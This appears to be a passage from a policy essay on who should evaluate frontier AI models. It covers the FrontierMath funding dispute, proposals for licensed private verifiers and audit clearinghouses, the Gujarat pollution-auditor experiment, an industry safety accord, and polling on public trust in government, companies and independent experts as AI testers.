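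The mathematicians who had written the problems were angrier than most. Six of them told Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, that they had not known OpenAI would have access that others lacked, and most were unsure whether they would have contributed had they known. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, admitted that the group should have been more open, but said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. OpenAI had many of the problems and their solutions, and only a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. Epoch AI had held back a separate set of problems to check OpenAI's results itself.

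No public evidence has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of o3, and it solved only about 10%. The gap has innocent explanations, since OpenAI's earlier test used more computing power and a different version of the model, and Epoch AI had updated the problem set. But anyone who had learned in January about the hidden funding had reason to suspect wrongdoing, and Epoch AI was poorly placed to reassure them. Besiroglu left in April to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI models.

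Epoch AI could have avoided the damage by refusing the secrecy clause, telling the mathematicians who was paying, and keeping more of the solutions from OpenAI. It now publishes far more about its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of at least $70,000, including a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath from the foundation Coefficient Giving in March 2025. The same foundation gave $22.7 million in October 2026, so readers can see how much Epoch AI relies on Coefficient Giving. METR's critics likewise know about its free tokens and shared offices because METR disclosed them. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict of interest before they rely on a result, though it does not remove the conflict.

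### What universities can test

University researchers usually want to publish everything, and other groups can often rerun their work. Academics also write tests that governments use, such as Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench. The studies of political slant in Chinese and American models needed only the access that any customer has.

Much of what METR and Apollo Research do requires more than ordinary access to a model. A professor with a customer account cannot examine an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards or search its training records. The developer may also replace the model halfway through a study. Studying open models avoids several of these problems but does not reveal how closed models behave.

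Academics can also get into trouble for testing. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that people who find flaws in AI systems lack the protections and reporting channels that software security researchers have built up over decades. A doctoral student who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, to test whether it will answer, may break the terms of service, so the company could close her account or threaten to sue. If the chatbot answers, publishing her prompt would help would-be attackers. Other companies' models may have the same flaw, and she may not know whom to tell.

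Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security bugs, and would promise not to punish anyone who tests in good faith. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. The student would report the prompt privately and give the companies time to fix it, and could then publish without losing her account.

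The promise does not bind prosecutors, though a company's permission makes a charge of unauthorised access harder to sustain. It also protects researchers only in using the access they already have, so the developer still decides who can study an unreleased model. A university with good legal protection would be more open than METR is inside Anthropic, but it would still see less.

### Nobody elected them

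The redactions in METR's assessment soon caused a dispute with Parliament. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the missing material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same heading, that his committee needed evidence to judge the risks to the country, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

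Nobody voted for METR, no parliament chose its tasks, and no public body can dismiss its leaders for a bad report. METR sometimes explains itself to legislators, as when its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. But senators who disliked his answers could not replace him, and a British parliamentary committee has even less power over a nonprofit in California.

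A state institute might not have got Byrne the evidence either. If AISI had seen the same material under a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, it would probably have had to promise confidentiality too. But Byrne's committee could then have called in the minister to explain why the government had accepted those terms, and Parliament could have changed the law or the institute's budget. State testing does have a real advantage here, though a smaller one than "democratic accountability" suggests.

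Defenders of nonprofits reply that METR has to protect its reputation, since it would lose donors and readers if it were caught hiding a bad result to keep working inside Anthropic. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the public will believe a nonprofit's results, at least when outsiders can discover mistakes, but it gets weaker as more of the evidence is kept secret. It doesn't answer the argument from right, which holds that the people at risk are owed a say in how much risk is acceptable, even if they trust the evaluator completely.

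Publishing test methods is a better reply. It lets rival experts criticize them, and it meets the argument from right in a small way, because voters and legislators cannot have a say in choices they have never heard of. If a published method shows that a tester gave volunteers only an afternoon, a legislature can insist on a week. But nobody has to respond to what is published. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if it has little influence on developers' decisions, and Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public accountability and oversight.

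Competition among testers could also expose errors and reduce the influence of any one group's donors or friendships, but only if several groups examine the same claim. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, and readers of METR's November assessment cannot compare it with a second group's reading of the redacted evidence. Developers also choose which groups get access, so groups competing for it may have a reason to be agreeable. Even if competition worked well, it would only make the findings more accurate, without letting the people who live with the risk choose the testers.

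The argument from right has little force against METR's measurements, which concern matters of fact. It has much more force against the early-warning threshold, because Anthropic wrote the threshold itself and METR only judged whether the company's models had crossed it. A legislature could set that threshold and still leave the measuring to METR, provided it also gave METR a right of entry and gave someone accountable to voters a right to see the evidence.

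## The case for private evaluators under public supervision

Several current proposals would write this division of labour into law. An elected government would decide which risks matter and how much risk is too much, and would answer to voters for those decisions. Private testers licensed or appointed by the state would check whether each model meets the standard.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out one of the most developed versions of this case. Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry hands value judgments to people nobody elected. In 2021, for example, an international standards body published ways to measure bias in AI systems. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and regulators decide what counts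 as discrimination, and they answer to the public in ways that a committee of engineers does not. In a "regulatory market", the government would set the outcomes it wants, license several private regulators that can achieve them, and require developers to hire one. Besides testing, these firms could impose rules on their clients and fine them.

### How authority reaches a private tester

A private tester in such a system has only the authority delegated to it. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a law and puts an agency in charge, and the agency licenses testers to examine developers' models. The agency and voters must be able to learn about careless tests, because otherwise the agency cannot punish the tester and voters cannot hold anyone accountable.

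Voters' influence over private evaluators is as indirect as their influence over a state institute, and delegation adds another problem if the law is too vague to guide the people who apply it. Hadfield and Clark describe how a government might license firms to test whether models help people make biological weapons. A firm would qualify if its work "warrants high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts at misuse, and a group of experts would decide what those words mean. This is sensible while the science is still developing, but it also leaves unelected experts to decide how much risk the public bears, which is the problem regulatory markets are supposed to solve.

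The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a similar system for the largest American developers. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), its sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July and it is still in committee. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The bill is much less precise about how much of this risk is acceptable, requiring only that a model's expected benefits outweigh it.

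Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The 100 expected deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to $1 billion, so the model passes easily. A verifier that put the chance at 25% would fail the model, and so might one that thought no commercial benefit could justify even a 1% chance of such a disaster. Firms applying for a verifier's licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and a Commerce Department official would decide whether these were adequate. If the official approved two firms that weighed catastrophe differently, developers could choose between them.

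A licence is only useful if the agency can revoke it. Hadfield and Clark accept that this requires technically skilled officials and enough competing firms for developers to switch, and they suggest capping each firm's market share if necessary. If only three firms could test the most advanced models, revoking one firm's licence would leave its clients waiting for the other two, so officials would be tempted to issue a warning instead.

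Officials also need a way to judge the private evaluators. For self-driving cars, Hadfield and Clark suggest using accident rates. Accidents happen daily, so officials could soon spot a lax private regulator. For the gravest AI risks, such as epidemics, officials can't wait for a similar record to build up, so they would have to judge an evaluator's methods instead of its results. That takes much of the expertise they would need to run the tests themselves.

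The most obvious weak point is the contract between tester and developer. Hadfield and Clark would let developers choose, pay and switch their private regulators. They expect these regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because each must meet the government's standard to keep its licence. That works only if the government notices when a regulator falls short. Otherwise, developers have a strong incentive to hire the cheapest and most lenient one.

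### Who picks, who pays and who can strike off

Fathom, an American think tank, promotes a version in which "independent verification organisations" certify AI systems. Its *Congressional Briefing* describes a market that ties testers' work to "democratically-rooted outcomes". Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) records a February 2026 panel at which Shana Mansbach of Fathom explained the plan. Government would choose outcomes such as child safety, data privacy and keeping systems under control, and the verifiers would work out how to test for them. Developers would seek certificates to attract customers, get insurance and protect themselves in court, where judges would presume that a certified company had taken proper care unless the other side showed otherwise. People harmed by a wrongly certified model would therefore find it harder to sue.

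American states have begun to try the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a California bill backed by Fathom failed, Virginia is studying the model, and Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

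The FRONTIER Act would partly deter verifiers from being lenient with developers. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. Leniency towards one client would therefore put its whole business at risk. But the penalty depends on someone discovering that a model fell short, and the verifier may think that unlikely.

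The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal is partly a response to recent Supreme Court decisions that its authors expect to weaken the independence of federal agencies. But a president who could pressure an agency could presumably pressure a federal clearinghouse too. And if joining remains optional, a developer that dislikes its auditor could leave.

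Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Companies would hire auditors on standard terms that make it harder to shop around for a lenient one, while researchers look for better ways to pay auditors. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get much of this work.

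| Design | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who can strike the tester off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developer, among licensed firms | Developer | Government |
| Verification organisations | Developer, among approved ones | Developer | The government that approved them |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, among licensed ones | Developer | Commerce Department |
| Brundage and colleagues | Developer, on standard terms | Developer, until something better is found | Nonprofit supervisor |
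| Federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Participating developers, through fees | Clearinghouse |

The designs also differ in who sees the results. In a regulatory market, the government would audit the private regulators. Customers, insurers and courts would rely on the certificates that Fathom's verifiers issue. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and would give the public a summary or a redacted version. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The verifier would also have a legal right to unredacted records, which METR lacks at Anthropic. But a British parliamentary committee would still have to ask the company or the American government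 for a copy of the report.

Even a well-chosen auditor may be unable to detect a company's deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out any significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Better rules on hiring and payment would make auditors more willing to report deception but would not help them detect it.

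### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat already had private auditors under public supervision. Its High Court had introduced them in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, had to renew it every two years and could lose it for false reporting. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

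These rules had little effect. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably invented readings instead of taking them. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

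- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
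- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know about the re-checks, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

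Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings that met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention from the regulator than much lower readings. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when researchers compared the same firms' audits under each system, so the main cause was the incentives, not the replacement of dishonest auditors by honest ones.

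The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so these plants risked the most if auditors reported honestly.

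### What the experiment shows about AI auditors

In the old Gujarat system, companies chose and paid licensed private testers, and a regulator could revoke the testers' licences. Regulatory markets and the FRONTIER Act have the same formal structure. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that licensing, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not keep auditors honest when their clients hire them and nobody checks their work. Hadfield and Clark could fairly reply that their model requires the government to audit results, which Gujarat's regulator hardly did, but the whole system would then depend on those audits.

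The clearinghouse is closest to the new system because it would assign auditors and pay them through a central body. But the researchers tested the system's four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although other evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also give reasons to think the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency still win business, and without re-checks, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report. A clearinghouse that changed only how auditors are selected and paid would leave out half of the combination that worked.

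Re-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a saved model does not change from week to week as a factory's emissions do. But two laboratories that measure the same chimney should get about the same number, whereas a second team of AI testers may find a danger that the first missed simply because it had a better idea. The first team may still have been honest and careful, so a fine or a pay cut might punish bad luck. Gujarat could also average each auditor's errors over many readings and choose among dozens of audit firms. AI has only a handful of leading developers and few qualified testers, so a fair score for each tester would take years to compile, and random assignment might send a team to a model it was not equipped to test.

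Duflo and colleagues measured whether auditors told the truth, but not whether people in Gujarat trusted the audits or had even heard of them. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports, but that is evidence only of what companies facing penalties believed. The researchers also did not compare the reformed private auditors with government inspectors doing the same work, so the results cannot show that private testing is better than state testing. They warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

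AI Frontiers would address the conflict of interest by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to hire strict testers. This could work well for ordinary harms, though Mansbach said insurers were refusing to cover AI products. It would work less well for a catastrophe that cost more than the insurer could pay, because the insurer would have no reason to worry about losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Insurance also doesn't settle who decides how much risk the public should accept.

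One objection to all these designs is that supervisors who never run tests will lose the ability to judge those who do. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need their own technical expertise, while Cordelli warned that outsourcing erodes it. The Gujarat experiment does not answer the objection, because the regulator left the re-checks to engineering colleges but kept inspecting plants and taking its own readings. It inspected the plants in the study 8,627 times between 2008 and 2011, so its staff knew what a plausible reading looked like. An AI agency that only read reports would lack that knowledge and might not notice that a whole group of testers was using an outdated method. Outside experts could help, and the FRONTIER Act would let expert panels advise on licences, but the best-qualified experts may work for the testers or the developers. The objection justifies keeping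 some testing inside government, although a supervisor could stay competent by repeating a sample of private tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

### Six companies and their auditors

The United States is about to try a much looser version of this approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text said the steps could later be made law. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and aim to hold a first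 board review by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, an omission Desai (2026) complained about in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from rules that exclude less qualified competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, makes a similar case and openly argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Their commercial interest does not make them wrong. Under the accord, one company could keep its promise by hiring a team with months of access to its unreleased models, and another by hiring a consultancy to read its policies for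 a week.

The accord gives these auditors little public authority. An elected president signed it, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, no public body licenses them, and their reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Even Gujarat's old system gave the regulator a copy of each report and the power to strike off the auditor. The accord could still be useful if it gets outsiders into companies that have so far kept them out. To judge it, people would need to know whom each company hired, what the auditors could examine and whether they may publish unfavorable findings.

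### A bill without licences

In October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's own confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said a clause that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

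The case against requiring licences is reasonable. Licences take time to set up, they could shut out small nonprofits, and an administration could use them to favour testers whose findings it liked. Unlicensed evaluators can also work under strict rules. The FRONTIER Act itself requires no licence for the narrower task of checking whether developers follow their own published safety plans, but it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the result.

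But Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to make private regulators accountable to the public, and Anthropic's draft bill drops it even though Clark works there. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which predates the leak, had counted Anthropic among the companies converging on independent verification. The draft shows that companies can support outside verification while disagreeing with its advocates about who should control the verifiers. Without licences to revoke, officials could publicly criticise an evaluator they thought careless, but developers could go on hiring it.

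## Whom the public trusts to test AI

When pollsters make people choose between governments and AI companies, most surveys find that people prefer governments, but they tend to prefer independent experts to both when that is an option. Supporters of state testing often assume that people will believe a government's findings about AI more readily than anyone else's, and these surveys support that only in part. Pollsters also almost always ask who should test or regulate AI rather than whose results people would believe.

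### Experts, governments and companies

In October 2023, about three weeks before the British government launched its own AI safety institute, Deltapoll interviewed roughly 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries for the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, commissioned by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In Britain, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe, and 62% said they would support a government-backed AI safety institute doing so. Across the nine countries, agreement on experts ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore, and support for a government-backed institute ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. The questions were separate, so respondents didn't have to choose between experts and an institute, and at least 38% of those in Britain must have agreed with both.

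Later American surveys compared several options. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 survey in which Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of adults who should test the safety of AI systems before release. People could give more than one answer. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about the development and use of AI. Anthropic (2026) paid for that survey. The company has proposed mandatory independent testing, so the strong result for independent experts suits it, although the result for AI companies was unflattering.

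Two polls from June 2026 did not offer independent experts as an answer. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between letting companies write their own safety standards and check themselves, and having the federal government set the standards and check the companies. The institute favours binding safety rules, but it gave respondents an argument for each side and published its full wording. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which the polling firm sponsored itself, 1,690 adults answered a question about a new Anthropic model that the company and the US government were fighting over: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" They could choose the government or Anthropic, or say they did not know enough about the situation.

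The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

| Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should run safety tests before release? (2025) | 72 | 48 | 37 |
| Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? (late 2025) | 43 | 20 (federal) | 15 |
| Who should set safety standards and check compliance? (June 2026) | not an option | 62 | 24 |
| Whom do you trust more to judge this model? (June 2026) | not an option | 30 | 14 (Anthropic) |

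In the survey, 56% of respondents said they did not know enough about the dispute over Anthropic's model to have an opinion. The government's two-to-one lead therefore comes from fewer than half of the respondents, and it doesn't show whether they would have preferred a university to either side. In the same survey, 89% supported making companies submit their most powerful systems to independent, third-party evaluators before deployment. That figure is probably a little high, because Verasight's question had no "unsure" option.

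The government's lead over companies may also be fairly new. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that in June 2018 Americans trusted tech companies and non-governmental organisations more than governments to manage AI. Few people had used a chatbot then, and the survey used different questions, so it shows only that the present ranking is not fixed.

### What "independent experts" means to people

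Brundage and colleagues cite polling as evidence that Americans prefer testing by independent experts even to direct government testing. The Gallup figures are consistent with this, but they give less support to Brundage and colleagues' own proposal, in which developers would hire the auditors. Respondents who favor independent experts may be picturing a professor rather than a firm paid by the developer.

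The phrase also has an unfair advantage over "the government", because "independent" implies that the tester is free from pressure and "expert" implies that it is competent, the two things respondents would otherwise have to worry about. A pollster could remove much of this advantage by describing every option in the same concrete way: a university team that takes no money from AI companies, a firm that the developer pays, a firm that a regulator picks, and a government laboratory whose head answers to Parliament. I expect the gap would shrink, but none of these surveys tried this.

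People may also want different institutions for different jobs. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. In the resulting report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), international scientific organisations came first among the bodies that people thought should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and the companies. Bryson Gillette separately asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, and one in five respondents trusted nobody. The trusted sources it lists include university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, but no national agency.

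Respondents had read about the benefits and risks of advanced AI before they answered, which may have affected both results. Even so, the contrast fits the distinction between having the right to decide and being believed. Many Americans seem willing to let a public agency decide what happens to a dangerous technology, but would rather hear from a professor how dangerous it is. That would suit a system in which the state sets the risk thresholds and someone else tests models against them.

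### Partnerships and trade-offs

When a survey lets Americans choose a partnership to run AI systems, many do. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. It asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The seven possible answers were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, and both the US government and private firms had moderate support.

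This is weak evidence about whom people trust to test AI, because managing and operating an AI system is a far bigger job than testing one. A person could refuse to let the government run a superhuman AI and still trust a government laboratory to test it. Some people surely chose "none of the above" because they distrusted everyone on the list, though Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as roughly equivalent to having no opinion.

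Each extra point of importance that people gave to close monitoring, on a ten-point scale, raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and their odds of choosing the US government by about 12%. But people who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. A joint finding, like the British and American report on Kimi K3, might therefore appeal most to people who care about oversight and less to those who see AI mainly as a race.

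In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI policies and asked which policy they preferred (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each policy put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either the government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People therefore had to weigh these features against each other, and because the researchers combined them at random, they could measure how much each one mattered.

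People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. They chose policies that gave authority to the government instead of firms only about three points more often. That small preference came from only four of the seven countries: China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern complex technology. If so, an argument for state testing that persuades people in Britain may be less persuasive in a country whose citizens doubt that their government could do the testing.

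### How wording changes the answer

Polls show large majorities in favour of government testing, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that government experts would test the most advanced models for national security risks before release. It added that supporters thought this would catch serious risks, while critics feared it would give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American progress. It then asked, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" Support was 59%, with 23% opposed and 18% unsure.

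A month earlier, YouGov had polled 1,000 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that advocates government testing of AI for harms to children as well as threats to national security. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% supported a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Both sponsors had a policy aim, but their estimates of support differed by 23 points. The samples and answer options also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from the arguments that the AI Policy Institute included.

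The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight questions about federal oversight that the institute asked one group of voters. Support ranged from 59%, for testing by government experts, to 78%. A bill requiring companies to conduct safety tests before release got 71%, even though respondents read that it might slow innovation and give the government too much control. Perhaps people care more that somebody tests the models than that officials do it, although the questions also differed in other ways.

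Majority support for a policy can disappear when a poll mentions the policy's drawbacks. Fathom, a think tank that promotes private verification, reports in *AI Governance* that 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of human-level AI until people understand the risks better. Support fell to about half when Fathom asked about coordinating the slowdown internationally, and fell further when Fathom added that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. No poll about state testing has asked people to accept a comparable trade-off, such as higher taxes or a six-month wait for a model that might help cure a disease.

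Pollsters have learned more about which harms people want testers to look for. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 88% wanted tests for national security and 87% wanted tests for effects on children and families. Majorities also wanted tests for each of the 11 harms the institute listed, including scams and damage to mental health. Respondents didn't have to rank the harms or pay for the extra tests, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up. But it supports the premise about value judgments in the argument from right, since the public's list of harms is longer than CAISI's.

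### Trust changes sides with the presidency

An election can change which people believe a government institute, even if its scientists and methods stay the same. The best evidence that this could happen in AI comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. It asked Americans how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, first in 2024, under Joe Biden, and again in February 2026, under Donald Trump. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the second survey, of 5,119 adults. The table, based on Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the percentage with little or no confidence. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

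| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government, but two years later Democrats were 13 points more likely to lack it. The national total moved by only five points, so it doesn't show most of this change. Views of companies also split by party, but less sharply. Overall, more Americans lacked confidence in the government than in companies, so the government's wins in head-to-head polls may not indicate strong trust. However, the two questions describe different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

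These surveys cannot separate party loyalty, the obvious explanation for the change, from the effect of what each administration did, just as polls about the CDC could not isolate the effect of one faulty test. Democrats who had read the order against "woke AI" had a new reason to doubt that the government would judge models fairly, while Republicans who had disliked Biden's approach had a reason to feel reassured. Some of the change may therefore be trust that people placed intelligently, in O'Neill's sense, and some may be reflex.

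Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 89% in India and 22% in Greece. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country and 47% did not, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported on a different survey, included in Stanford University's AI Index, in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

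People also trust some foreign governments more than others. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that in the same 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. If this carries over to testing, an American institute would have trouble persuading people in the rest of the world even when its work was excellent, and it might help if a European institute also signed the report.

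Partisanship has had much less effect on support for testing than on confidence in the government. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought that the government should have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans favoured establishing CAISI in law. The question included the argument that a law would keep testing consistent regardless of who is in office, which is likely to appeal to whichever party is out of power.

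The Institute for Family Studies poll suggests that support for a policy can depend on who is named as backing it. When the question described vetting as a White House policy, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported it. When the question asked about testing for national security and family well-being without mentioning the White House, the two groups' support was equal. This is only a hint, because the questions also differed in substance. Verasight ran an experiment on a different policy, a plan to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

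### Why support for testing is not belief in the results

Democrats are the clearest case of people who want the government to review AI models but doubt its ability to regulate them. In February 2026, 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In an AI Policy Institute poll that June, 70% preferred a system in which companies must submit their most advanced models for government review. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 44% would have held both views. The two polls used different samples and defined Democrats slightly differently, so that figure is rough, but the overlap must be large.

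Someone who distrusts the current administration may still reasonably want a law that forces companies to hand over their models for testing. She may trust the companies even less, expect a better government to use the law later, or think an imperfect test is better than none. If the government then announces that a model is safe, she may suspect that ministers wanted to please the company. She may immediately believe a finding that the model is dangerous, because it goes against what she sees as the government's interest.

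Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that, across their seven countries, people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to support regulating AI. Support for regulation is therefore a poor guide to how many people trust the regulator. A poll in favour of state testing is evidence that voters would welcome a testing law, but not that they would accept an unwelcome finding from the testing institute. Such polls do bear on perceived legitimacy, since they show that many people think the government has a right to examine models. Researchers would need to measure separately whether people think its judgments deserve acceptance.

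### Experiments with certificates

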